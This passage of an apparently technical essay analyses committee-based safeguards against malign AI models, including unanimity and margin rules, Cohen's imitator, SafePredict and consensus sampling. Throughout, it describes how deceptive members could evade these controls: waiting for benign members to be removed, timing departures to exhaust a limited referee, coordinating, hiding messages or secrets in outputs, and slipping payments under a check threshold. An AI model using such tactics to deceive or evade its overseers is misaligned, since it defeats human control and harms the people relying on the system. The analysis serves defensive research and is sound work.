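| 2 | 102 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 256 | 20 | 11 |

The first permitted mistake removes more than nine tenths of the queries, and each further one removes far fewer. If ten mistakes are permitted, the committee needs no queries, because halving makes at most ten mistakes. For some committees of 1,024, no method can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes without queries. Even with queries, these committees can't guarantee a combined total of fewer than ten queries and mistakes, because replacing each query with a guess would add at most one mistake.

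The figure of 44 for c = 1 comes from a schedule in which the committee starts by overruling minorities of up to 44 members and lowers this limit by one after each query. If it makes its mistake after ten queries, at most 34 members remain, and the unanimity rule leads to at most 33 more queries. The total is then at most 10 + 1 + 33 = 44 bad rounds.

Zhang and Chaudhuri also give a rule that is optimal for any particular committee: no deterministic rule allowed the same number of mistakes has a lower worst-case total of queries and mistakes. When the members disagree, the rule works out how many further queries and mistakes an opponent could force if the committee answers yes, answers no or queries, and it picks the option with the smallest total. If the committee answers yes and is wrong, it keeps the members that said no and is allowed one fewer mistake. If it queries, the number of mistakes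 allowed stays the same, and the opponent decides which side is kept.

On the committee of payment limits, the optimal rule cannot improve on the totals in the table, because an opponent can force exactly those totals. The rule does much better on a committee that splits evenly whenever its members disagree. But to calculate the numbers, the user has to know how every member would answer every input that might still arrive. Nobody has this information about large neural networks, so thresholds based on counting votes are more realistic.

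Balsubramani notes that the rule with a mistake budget assumes the committee learns the correct answer in every round, whether or not it abstained. In the realizable case, a unanimous answer is right, so the committee doesn't need to be told the correct one. But somebody must check every decision that overrules a minority.

If the referee is the only source of correct answers, a budget may save the referee no work. Members that dissent one at a time can make the committee overrule a minority k − 1 times, and the referee has to check each of those decisions afterwards. The committee still gains speed, because it can act before the check. The budget saves the referee work only when correct answers come from another source, such as a supplier who complains about an unpaid invoice.

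A committee of mostly malign members can also make its permitted mistakes on the most harmful actions. With 64 members and c = 1, the committee overrules any minority of fewer than eight. If 63 malign members all approve the transfer of the company's reserves, the committee overrules the one benign member and uses its one permitted mistake on that transfer. If automatic payments are capped at $1,000 each, the same mistake costs at most $1,000, and permitting it lowers the limit on queries from 63 to 16. A mistake budget is therefore reasonable where the user has limited the harm of a single mistake, and otherwise it should be zero.

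Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce the query count by excluding some of the queries. They study a stream of ordinary inputs, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, into which an attacker inserts any number of others. Abstentions on inserted inputs are not counted. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that knows the distribution can keep to an expected two abstentions on ordinary inputs and at most about 32d mistakes. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the hypotheses produce every possible pattern of answers.

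This is a large improvement for infinite classes of hypotheses, for which halving has no bound. It doesn't help a committee of 1,024, since halving makes at most ten mistakes without any queries. The work also confirms that making very few mistakes can still require many abstentions, even under this more lenient way of counting. For some classes with d = 1, a learner that doesn't know the distribution must abstain on a constant fraction of all rounds to keep its expected mistakes below a certain constant.

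### Kosoy's margin rule

Vanessa Kosoy answered Christiano's example with a rule that tolerates some mistakes but not those that malign hypotheses cause. She described it in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* for yes-or-no decisions and deterministic hypotheses with prior weights. The malign hypotheses together weigh at most ε, and the true one weighs at least δ, so the learner can discard every hypothesis lighter than δ at the start. In each round, it adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that support each answer. It acts if one answer's total exceeds the other's by more than ε or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other answer. Otherwise, it queries.

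Cohen explained why the margin protects the user. The malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε, so if "yes" leads by more than ε, it would still lead without them, even if they all vote the same way. The learner therefore does what it would have done without them.

Kosoy counts the queries in two phases. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so it removes about half the weight. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. Once the surviving weight is on the order of ε, a query may remove only one hypothesis, but each hypothesis weighs at least δ, so only about ε/δ are left. The total is about log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for deterministic humans, though he and Kosoy disagreed about how large ε/δ would be.

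In a committee of k equally weighted members, each has weight 1/k, so δ = 1/k and ε = b/k, where b is now the maximum number of malign members the committee can contain. The ratio ε/δ is b, and Kosoy's estimate becomes log(k/b) + b. The committee acts if one answer leads by more than b votes or if all remaining members agree.

When the committee queries with n members remaining, the larger side leads by at most b, so it has at most (n + b)/2 members. At most that many members survive the query, so the number in excess of b falls from n − b to at most half that. This excess starts at k − b and falls below 1 after at most ⌊log₂(k − b)⌋ + 1 queries. At most b members then remain, and they can cause at most b − 1 further queries. The committee therefore makes at most b + ⌊log₂(k − b)⌋ queries in total. For 1,024 members, this gives the following limits.

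| Malign members, at most | Votes needed to act while all 1,024 members remain | Most queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 518 | 19 |
| 100 | 563 | 109 |
| 512 | 769 | 521 |
| 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

With at most ten malign members, the worst case falls from 1,023 queries to 19, even if only one member is perfect and the other thousand or so are occasionally wrong. The earlier lower bound does not apply because this rule allows some mistakes. When a single member disagrees with the other 1,023, the committee follows the majority, even though the dissenter may be right. At most ten of those 1,023 votes are malign, so the committee would have acted the same way without them. The rule assumes that mistakes that do not depend on malign votes are harmless.

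That is one of four safety assumptions in Kosoy's proposal. The first is that the true hypothesis is present with at least a known weight. In a committee, this means that one member is perfect, because otherwise the rule could eliminate every good member through queries. Members that err by chance break this assumption. The second is a known limit on the malign weight. A user cannot find this limit by testing the members, because malign members pass the same tests as benign ones. If the user sets b to 10 and the committee contains 600 malign members, those 600 can together outvote the other 424.

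The third assumption is that any committee with only non-malign members behaves safely. Kosoy wanted a formal justification for this, and elsewhere in the discussion she gave a reason to doubt it. A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. At a chemical plant, for example, one model's plan may be to shut off the cooling water for maintenance while the reactor is idle, and another's may be to start the reactor with the cooling on. Either plan is safe if the committee follows it throughout, but a committee that shuts off the water under the first plan and then starts the reactor under the second causes an accident. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy is complicated to describe, even given a full description of the human demonstrator.

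Kosoy's last assumption is that a query never makes safe behaviour unsafe, though she said that this "can and should be questioned". It is plausible for a payment, which can usually wait until morning. It is less plausible for a vehicle in traffic or a power grid, where the delay itself can cause harm. Christiano listed a version of this problem among the proposal's open questions, asking whether many aligned systems might all stop and wait at the same time.

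The margin is of little use when most members may be malign. If the user can be sure of only one benign member, b is k − 1, and an answer needs a lead of more than k − 1 votes. Only a unanimous committee of k can give that lead, so Kosoy's rule becomes the unanimity rule, which queries at every disagreement. The two rules are nearly the same even when b is well below k − 1. Suppose training yields a benign model about once in a hundred runs, and a committee of 1,024 has ten perfect members and 1,014 malign ones. Under Kosoy's rule, the committee at first queries only when five or more members dissent, but that threshold falls to one after two queries. It may need 1,008 queries, six fewer than the 1,014 possible under the unanimity rule. If the user knows that at least ten members are perfect, the earlier rule for a block of g members needs at most 101 queries.

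## Committees whose best member errs or answers in probabilities

The unanimity rule is safe only if some member never errs. Over a long run, every member of a real committee will probably err at least once, and the rule may then remove all the benign members.

### Giving each member an error allowance

Suppose the user correctly expects the best member to err at most m times. The committee can still act when all remaining members agree and query otherwise, but it should remove a member only after the referee has shown it to be wrong m + 1 times. The best member is then never removed. Whenever the remaining members agree on a wrong answer, the best member is wrong too, so the committee makes at most m mistakes.

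Every query reveals an error by at least one remaining member. Each of the other k − 1 members can make m + 1 such errors before it leaves, and the best member can make m. The number of queries is therefore at most

(k − 1)(m + 1) + m = k(m + 1) − 1.

For 32 members and m = 2, this is 31 × 3 + 2 = 95 queries. An opponent can force all 95 by having the members err one at a time. Weighted majority with β = 1/2 never queries, but it could make 16 mistakes with the same committee, compared with two here. With m = 0, the formula again gives k − 1.

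The user has to choose m in advance. Setting m too high only adds queries, up to 31 for each extra permitted error in a committee of 32. If m is too low, the committee may remove the member it depends on.

The allowance should cover the errors of a benign member, even if a malign member makes fewer. In the first section's payments example, an allowance of ten lets a committee of 32 keep the benign model even though it wrongly rejects ten invoices. The query limit rises from 31 to 351, or 3.5% of the 10,000 rounds. While the benign model remains, the committee acts only on answers this model also gives, so it cannot approve the transfer of the company's reserves.

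Malign members can still cause the committee to make more mistakes. If the members' errors were unrelated, the committee would repeat few of the best member's m errors, because some other member would usually give the right answer and the disagreement would trigger a query. But malign members can give the same wrong answer when the best member errs, so that the committee acts on it without querying the referee. To do this, they have to predict the best member's errors, which may not be hard for models trained on similar data.

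The harm malign members can do depends on what the best member gets wrong. If the best member is benign, they can only let through acceptable errors, such as a wrongly rejected invoice. If it is merely the most accurate model available and occasionally approves a forged invoice, they can ensure that nobody checks the forgery.

### Why the m mistakes are unavoidable

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that for some classes of hypotheses, any rule that makes finitely many queries, however cautious, risks making at least m mistakes. Their example has only one hypothesis, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing between members.

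Suppose a committee's members all agree on an endless supply of new inputs, the best member may err twice, and the user will accept one mistake. Whenever the committee queries, the opponent has the referee confirm the members' answer. The first time the committee acts, the opponent makes that action wrong. The members have now erred at most once, so they might err again. The user won't accept a second mistake, so the committee has to query in every round from then on. The result also holds for randomized rules if the user limits the expected number of mistakes.

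A user who accepts more than m mistakes can save queries. Zhang and Chaudhuri run their optimal rule for the realizable case on an enlarged class, which contains every variant of each member that differs from it on at most m inputs. With a mistake budget c of at least m, the total number of queries and mistakes is at most

e(c + 1) · k^(1/(c + 1 − m)),

where e is about 2.72. For 32 members and m = 2, the formula gives 61 for a budget of three mistakes and 43 for a budget of four. At c = 2 it gives 260, far above the 95 from the simple count, so the formula is loose at that end. Their rule also needs the correct answer after every round, whereas the allowance rule learns only from its queries.

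### Limiting the error rate instead

Often nobody can put a number on m, because a model that errs once in a thousand rounds has no fixed limit on its errors over an indefinite run. *SafePredict*, by Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, limits the error rate on answered questions instead. The method works with any predictor, including a committee's combined answer, and decides each round whether to act on the prediction or refuse.

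SafePredict is a two-member version of randomized weighted majority. The predictor has a loss of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The other member is a dummy that always refuses and has a fixed loss of ε, the target error rate. SafePredict gives the predictor's answer with a probability equal to the predictor's share of the weight, and otherwise refuses. With a target of 1%, one error by the predictor lowers the odds of answering as much as 99 correct answers raise them. If the predictor errs more often than the target, its share of the weight shrinks and SafePredict comes to refuse in most rounds.

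The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data or the predictor. Over T* answered questions, the expected error rate exceeds ε by at most a term of order 1/√T*. If the predictor's own long-run error rate is below ε, the expected number of refusals is finite. A variant moves a small share of the dummy's weight back to the predictor in each round so the predictor can recover quickly after a bad period.

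For a target of 1% and 10,000 answered questions, the bound allows 100 errors plus up to about 165 more, if the two members start with equal weights and the user chooses the best learning rate. That may be acceptable for sorting mail, but the bound offers little protection against malign members, because the decision to refuse depends only on past losses. After 5,000 correct rounds, the method is nearly certain to act in round 5,001, even if the members disagree. The method must also be given the correct answer after every round, including the rounds in which it refused.

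### When members answer in probabilities

So far, a member's answer has been either right or wrong. A language model instead gives a probability to each possible answer, and the person it imitates may choose differently on two identical occasions. If a model gives "reject" a probability of 10% and the referee rejects, that probability may still be exactly right. A rule that removed members after a single surprising answer would therefore eventually remove the correct one.

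The imitator of Cohen and colleagues lowers a model's weight gradually instead. After each query, it multiplies the weight of every model by the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The demonstrator plays the part of the referee here. To choose its next action, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The user chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
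2. For every possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it queries.

Suppose three kept models give "approve" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and so give "reject" 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The lowest probabilities are 0.3 for "approve" and 0.1 for "reject", so the imitator approves by itself with probability 0.3, rejects by itself with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.6. If each model gives a single answer probability 1, this becomes the unanimity rule, because the lowest probability is 1 for the shared answer when all the models agree, and 0 for every answer when they don't, which makes the imitator query.

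The minimum prevents malign models from making an action more likely, because they can only lower the probability the imitator uses. If the second model is the true one, the demonstrator rejects with probability 0.2. The imitator's total chance of rejecting, including queries, is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22. In general, if the true model is among those kept and the query probability is θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, a factor that approaches 1 as queries become rare.

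### What the theorems guarantee

Three of Cohen and colleagues' theorems matter most for a committee. They assume that the true policy is in the class, with prior weight w. Theorem 1 limits the querying. If θ is the query probability in each round and A is the number of possible actions, then over an endless run

expected sum of θ³ ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

This forces the frequency of queries towards zero, though it does not put a finite limit on their number. The true policy stays among the kept models for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w (Theorem 2).

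Theorem 5 is about dangerous events. Suppose an event would have probability P over t rounds with the demonstrator in charge. Let S be the right-hand side of Theorem 1, and let x = t²S/P. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy is always among the kept models is at most

t²S / (ln(x/27) − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)/3))³.

This bound approaches zero as P does. The theorem requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. It sets no upper limit on how bad the event may be, whereas earlier results on imitation assume a known maximum loss in any round.

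In a committee of k equally weighted members, w is 1/k. By Theorem 2, a user who accepts a probability δ of ever dropping the true model should set α to δ/k. Theorem 1 then gives

A · (k/δ)³ · (24k + 12),

which is roughly 24A · k⁴/δ³. Three of the four factors of k come from α, which has to shrink as the committee grows, and the fourth comes from 1/w. Doubling the committee therefore multiplies the bound by about 16.

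For 32 members, two actions and δ = 1%, the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 5 × 10¹³. That sum cannot exceed the number of rounds, so the bound adds no information for runs shorter than about 50 trillion rounds. The unanimity rule makes at most 31 queries for a committee of the same size if the answers are deterministic and one member is perfect.

Theorem 5 is just as weak at this scale. Over 10,000 rounds with the same committee, its bound falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about 10^(−7,500,000). The theorem is informative when that probability is exactly zero, because the imitator then never causes the event as long as the true policy is kept. But neural networks almost never give any answer a probability of exactly zero.

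### How the simulation compares

In the travel-agency simulation from the first section, the imitator made 487 ± 53 queries in 32,768 steps, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Theorem 1 gives a far higher limit, about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries if the imitator's roughly half a million candidate policies start with equal weights.

Only about three eighths of the steps contained a request from a client, so the figure of 487 queries makes the imitator look slightly better than it was. It queried on roughly 4% of requests. It was also cautious, as the rule is designed to make it. After 1,000 steps of one run, the kept models assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to a particular recommendation for one client, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

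The toy problem is easy because the policies differ in only 12 numbers, so every answer from the demonstrator is evidence against a large share of the candidates at once. This may not hold for a committee with malign members, which can depart from the truth one at a time, as in Christiano's example. The simulation contained no models that behave this way.

The true bound for a committee of deliberate deceivers is probably far below k⁴ as well. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence disappointing. They say they found only a roundabout way to prove any bound and don't know whether a better bound holds under the same assumptions. They note that error bounds in ordinary Bayesian prediction grow with the logarithm of 1/w, or with 1/w if the predictor follows only the most probable model.

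Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2018), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, obtain a much smaller figure for a related problem. They study an ordinary Bayesian mixture that sees every outcome and ask how well it can bound its own error. They measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance, which takes the square roots of the true and predicted probabilities of each answer and adds up the squared differences. They construct an upper estimate of this distance that the learner can compute without knowing the truth, and which holds in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For k equally weighted models, the expected sum of the estimates over an endless run is at most

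2k(2 ln k + ln(1/δ)).

With 32 models and δ = 1%, this is about 738. A learner that refuses to act whenever the estimate exceeds 0.01 would refuse in at most about 74,000 rounds on average, however long it runs. The bound grows as k log k rather than k⁴.

However, the two results give different protection. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 still allows the mixture to give a 1% probability to an action that the true model would never take. If that action is a transfer of the company's reserves, a 1% risk in one round is too high. The imitator's minimum gives such an action zero probability as long as the true model is kept. It is unclear how much of the gap between k log k and k⁴ comes from this stronger protection and how much from the method of proof.

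### Consensus sampling

Both methods need a source of correct answers. A committee that writes programs or draws pictures may have none, because nobody can tell by inspection whether an output contains a hidden message or a planted vulnerability. The consensus sampling algorithm of Kalai and colleagues instead needs only to sample outputs from each model and compute the probability that each model assigns to any output.

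The user chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the k models the user believes to be safe on the prompt. The second, R, is the largest number of attempts. In each attempt, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws a candidate output from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that candidate. It then returns the candidate with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

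If it has returned nothing after R attempts, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models, s = 2, and the models assign a candidate probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The two smallest average 0.025 and all three average 0.03, so the algorithm accepts the candidate with probability 0.025/0.03, or about 83%. If instead a malign model produces a picture with a hidden message and assigns it a probability of 0.9, while the other two each assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts the picture with a probability of about one in 300,000.

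The division makes the risk easy to bound. In one attempt, the algorithm draws a candidate with a probability equal to the average over all k models, and then accepts it with the ratio above. The two averages over all k cancel, so the chance of returning a particular output in one attempt is the average of its s smallest probabilities. This cannot exceed its average probability under any chosen set of s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and over R attempts gives

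risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define what "unsafe" means beforehand.

The chance that one attempt succeeds is the same average summed over all outputs, which Kalai and colleagues call Z, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z measures how much the models overlap. If two of three models are safe and the smaller of their two probabilities for each output sums to 0.2 over all outputs, then Z is at least 0.1. Ten attempts then reduce the abstention rate to at most 35%, and 44 attempts reduce it below 1%. The risk bound grows with each attempt, and at 44 attempts it is 44 times the average risk of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can lower the abstention rate without raising the worst-case risk factor, or lower the risk factor without raising the abstention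 rate.

### Why one member can block everything when s = 1

A user who is sure of only one safe model can set s to 1. The numerator is then the lowest probability that any model gives to the candidate, as in the imitator. The safety bound still holds, so the risk is at most R times that of the safest model.

But one malign model can now prevent the committee from answering by putting all its probability on a meaningless string that no other model would produce. The lowest probability across the committee is then zero for every useful candidate, and also for the string itself, because the other models assign it zero probability. Z is therefore zero, and the algorithm abstains however many attempts it makes.

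For larger s, it takes s malign members to block a candidate, because the average of the s smallest probabilities is zero only if s models give the candidate zero. A committee with s safe members has at most k − s malign ones, which is fewer than s when s is more than half of k. The guarantee against frequent abstention therefore requires a safe majority whose outputs overlap, so training has to produce more benign models than malign ones rather than just one benign model.

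The unanimity rule removes a member that objects without reason after one query. Consensus sampling has no one to query and never removes members, so a malign member can obstruct every prompt.

### How the risk builds up over many prompts

The lack of removal also affects safety, because malign members keep their influence when their candidates fail and can try again on each prompt. Suppose the safe models produce an unsafe output on average once in a billion prompts and R is 44. The risk bound is then 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ for one prompt, 4.4% over a million prompts and 44% over ten million.

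The bound on how much of a secret can leak also grows with the number of responses. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm behaves as if it drew R outputs from the safe models and let the malign models choose only which of them to return, or whether to return anything. That choice has R + 1 possibilities, so one response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 5.5 bits with R = 44 attempts. A 67-bit secret therefore can't leak in full in one response, but the bound no longer rules this out after 13 responses.

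Consensus sampling therefore suits committees that answer a limited number of important prompts, or whose safe members have an extremely low risk. If the safe models never produce the unsafe output, the risk is zero for a run of any length.

### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested the mechanism in two small experiments, each with three sources, two of them safe. In the first, the sources produced 64-bit strings. One safe source was uniformly random, and the other gave each bit a 52% chance of being one. The malign source was random except that it hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in secret positions. Over 20,000 trials per setting, the algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly. It could do little to suppress a one-bit message, which a harmless random string contains half the time. The algorithm abstained less often when it was allowed more attempts.

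The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". The malign source hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each of its pictures, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. A random choice among the sources would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did in this experiment. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

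These abstention rates are close to what the formula predicts. The two safe sources were the same model, so they gave each ordinary picture the same probability p, and the malign source gave it zero. The two smallest probabilities, 0 and p, average p/2, so Z is 1/2. The predicted rates are then 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. With only 30 prompts, the differences from the observed rates are well within chance, and the data are also compatible with a rate of hidden messages as high as 12%.

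The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm works as designed when the safe models overlap completely. Separately trained models are much harder. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which Vyas, Kakade and Barak found very little overlap even between language models trained by the same method. Two models that differ slightly in their choice of words at each step can give almost any long text very different probabilities, and the overlap may shrink exponentially with the text's length.

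Kalai and colleagues suggest, mostly as future work, steering all the models towards the output of one small model that is too weak to hide anything. The large models could give the small model short hints or check its output.

Short answers avoid the problem. If each member gives one yes-or-no answer with certainty, consensus sampling can return an answer only if more than k − s members give it. With 64 members and s = 40, an answer needs at least 25 votes. At most 24 members are unsafe, so at least one of those votes comes from a safe member. Consensus sampling is thus a workable rule for the payments committee when no referee is available, but the user must be sure that at least 40 members are safe.

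### Replacing abstention with an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It follows the original algorithm for R attempts and records each rejected candidate. If every attempt fails, it takes the s candidates with the highest chances of acceptance, or all of them if there are fewer than s. From these, it returns the one whose k − s largest probabilities have the greatest sum.

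The risk bound gains a second term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this final step returns an unsafe output. The paper treats the second term as negligible, on the assumptions that safe models are in the majority and that R grows with a security parameter. Its proof argues that Z must be above zero. But a safe majority does not ensure this, because the safe models may have no outputs in common. Even a positive Z may be too small to help. If Z is one in a million and R is 65, the algorithm reaches the final step more than 99.99% of the time, and the bound then depends almost entirely on ρ, for which the proof gives no limit below 1.

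The image experiment shows how the final step can go wrong. The malign source assigns its own picture a probability of 1, while ordinary pictures have tiny probabilities. With two attempts, both fail a quarter of the time, and in eight ninths of those cases at least one rejected picture contains a hidden number. The largest probability any source assigns to that picture is 1, so the final step selects it. The new algorithm would return a picture with a hidden number in about 22% of all runs, and consensus sampling would have abstained in those runs. With four attempts, the figure falls to about 4%.

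The paper reports much better safety than consensus sampling in 8,000 simulated trials per setting. The safe models' probabilities were built from three existing language models, and the unsafe ones were created by perturbing them. The "safe rate" is the share of cases in which a safe model produced the final response, so abstentions lower it. The share in which an unsafe model produced the response is 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

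| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model | Consensus sampling: abstains | Consensus sampling: unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model | Reliable version: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% | 82.88% | 17.12% |
| Half unsafe | 15.83% | 72.52% | 11.65% | 81.49% | 18.51% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% | 67.90% | 32.10% |

The new algorithm gives far more answers, and a larger share of them come from safe models. But it returns an unsafe model's response about twice as often in two of the three settings. Which algorithm is better depends on how harmful an abstention is. If a person can take over the abstained cases, as in a committee with a referee, consensus sampling may be the better choice because it returns fewer responses from unsafe models. Counting these responses is only a rough measure of harm, because an unsafe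 model can produce a harmless response that the safe models would have given too.

Another variant brings back some feedback. If someone later finds that a returned response was unsafe, the algorithm identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. The method assumes that models cannot deny or alter the probabilities they reported, and that somebody can eventually recognise an unsafe response. The second assumption fails when a response contains a hidden message that no inspection can detect, and such messages were the reason for working without a referee.

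## Malign members that choose when to disagree

With a referee available, the unanimity rule seems to leave a malign member no good time to depart. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The committee still contains a benign member.
2. If a malign member gives an unacceptable answer, the benign member gives a different one, so the committee does not act.
3. The committee queries the referee, who supplies the right answer in time to prevent harm.
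4. The rule removes the malign member.

If all four steps hold, a malign model can behave well for 5,000 rounds or five million and still achieve nothing when it departs. The departure itself always triggers a query, even if queries have become very rare.

### Waiting for the benign member to leave

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen wrote that a malign model should wait if the system still consults an honest model but will probably drop it later. If the honest model will stay, the malign one can settle for a small influence on the answers. Its only other chance is that other malign models depart first and that the operators, tired of queries, start consulting fewer models.

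Hubinger described the most dangerous form of the patient strategy, in which the malign models copy the true one perfectly until the system no longer consults it, and then all depart from it at once. Cohen replied that this cannot happen if α, the setting that determines how many models his imitator keeps, is low enough. A higher α means fewer models are kept. With 64 equally weighted models and α = 0.1, the imitator keeps only ten, so a lone benign model has an 84% chance of being left out from the start.

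The unanimity rule removes a member only for its own errors, so malign members cannot push a benign member out by copying. Suppose the benign model wrongly rejects one invoice in a thousand, and the committee removes a member at its eleventh error. As long as the malign members answer correctly, each wrong rejection causes a query and counts against the benign model, which is removed after 11,000 invoices on average, or 22 days at 500 invoices a day. If the malign members wait for 30 days, there is an 88% chance that only they remain.

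The user can retire the committee earlier. If the benign model's errors occur at random, the chance that it has been removed within the first 5,000 payments is about 1.4%. The replacement committee also needs a benign member.

### Harm without disagreement

The second step assumes that a member can do harm only through its answers. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski also lists models that exploit security holes to communicate with or manipulate the outside world. Kosoy calls malign hypotheses "Cartesian" if they keep to the system's intended inputs and outputs, and "non-Cartesian" if they do not. The committee bounds cover only the Cartesian kind, because a non-Cartesian member could alter the vote count from inside the machine, making the benign member's agreement unnecessary.

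Kosoy pointed out that an action by the user and the same action by an AI system are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. For example, a clerk might always phone the supplier before approving a large payment. A benign model that imitates the clerk correctly predicts "approve", every other member agrees, and the system approves the payment without the phone call.

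When members answer in probabilities, a malign member can also differ only slightly from the true model. Suppose the true model gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 and "reject" 0.2, while a malign member gives 0.7 and 0.3. Cohen's imitator uses the lower figure for each action, so it approves with probability 0.7, rejects with probability 0.2 and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.1. Once the demonstrator's answers are included, approvals fall from 80% to 78% and rejections rise from 20% to 22%. Cohen thought a malign model might settle for a small influence like this.

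### When the referee can answer only a few queries

A referee with time for k − 1 queries can answer all those the unanimity rule makes, but Christiano was concerned with far larger collections of models. He argued that if the user can answer only a billion queries, and a billion competent malign models have goals opposite to the user's, the loss is at least that of the billionth-best opportunity for harm. If the loss were smaller, some malign model would have made a mistake, because it could have disagreed at a better opportunity that the user left unchecked.

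Suppose a committee has 63 malign members but the referee can answer only ten queries. The members' best opportunity to do harm would cost the company $1 million, the second best half of that, the third best a third, and so on. By Christiano's argument, the company should expect to lose about $100,000, the value of the tenth-best opportunity. If the user queries at random, Christiano considers the best 20 opportunities instead. At least one of them has no more than a 50% chance of a query, so the expected loss is at least $25,000, half the value of the 20th-best opportunity. Christiano said the argument was not fully formal. It needs so many malign models that no single one has much effect on when the user queries.

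Cohen objected that the malign models first decide when to disagree and their disagreement causes the query, so the user doesn't choose the rounds to query in advance. In the example, the first ten departures would all fail, using up the referee's time but benefiting only the malign members still in the committee. Cohen called this a public good among malign models, in the economist's sense that members benefit whether or not they contribute. He therefore saw no reason for a malign model to time its departure to exhaust the referee. He expected many to pick the same few important rounds, and a single query would then remove them all.

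Christiano doubted that the models would crowd together like this, because a competent model would not depart in a round where discovery is almost certain, however much is at stake, and would choose a less crowded one. Cohen compared the models to firms that compete until none makes a profit. Christiano answered that such firms would move to a less crowded market.

Under the unanimity rule, any departure causes a query as long as the referee has time left, so malign members cannot find a less crowded market. Cohen's reply therefore seems right for a committee that queries at every disagreement. Christiano's argument applies again if the user rations queries by importance. For example, if the referee sees only disputed payments above $10,000, a malign majority can approve payments of $9,999 without a check.

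The outcome also depends heavily on what the committee does when the queries run out. If it follows the majority, the remaining malign members can take the best opportunity still available. If it refuses every disputed payment, they can only obstruct the committee. Cohen thought of the query budget as a share of all rounds, so he could count a late departure that still causes a query as a success for the user.

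### Whether malign members would take turns

Hubinger thought Cohen's reply assumed that deceptive models cannot coordinate. He argued that if ten members agreed to sacrifice themselves, the eleventh could succeed. Cohen answered that each model gets only one chance and has no causal contact with the others. A model that stays out of the arrangement gains just as much from the sacrifices as one that joins it, so a cooperating model would have to help all the others, whether or not they cooperate. He thought no decision theory would recommend this.

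Hubinger replied that a large enough class must contain models that cooperate anyway, whatever one thinks of their reasoning, and that these should eventually outcompete the others. Cohen thought such models would be complicated to specify and so have little prior weight. He also denied that they would win, comparing them to people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen while less patient people eat it first.

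Another participant raised the possibility that the models may partly share goals. A model might prefer that another deceptive model take control over a 0.1% chance of taking control itself, with the experiment ending otherwise. If the end of the experiment is worth nothing to this model, it needs to value the other's success at only a little over a thousandth of its own. Cohen accepted that some models would reason this way but expected their total weight to be small. He argued that two random malign models would want such different things that each would see almost no value in a world the other had shaped.

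This answer suits a mixture over all possible programs better than it suits a committee. Members trained by the same method on similar data are not random draws, and if they are malign, they may well have similar aims. But similarity also works against them, because identical models depart on the same input and one query removes them all. To exhaust the referee, the members would need shared aims but different triggers, and some would have to depart before others. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence on whether trained networks could meet these conditions.

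A user with 64 members can avoid the question by making sure the referee can answer 63 queries. But the queries may all come on one day, and at ten minutes each they would take ten and a half hours.

### When the referee is wrong

A wrong answer from the referee can do more damage than a mistake by the committee. Suppose 63 malign members approve a forged invoice, the benign member rejects it, and the referee mistakenly approves it too. The company pays the invoice, and the rule removes the benign member for disagreeing with the referee. From then on, the malign members are unanimous, so no query to the referee will stop them.

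If the referee errs on 1% of queries, the chance of at least one error in 63 queries is 47%. Allowing each member one error before removal helps little, because it also raises the query limit to 127. In the worst case, the referee still has a 36% chance of contradicting the benign member at least twice. Both figures assume that the referee errs at random, but malign members choose when to disagree, so they can wait for the questions that people usually get wrong.

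### When every committee stops at once

A committee that controls a vehicle cannot wait for a person to answer, so it needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down. There may be no such fallback on a motorway.

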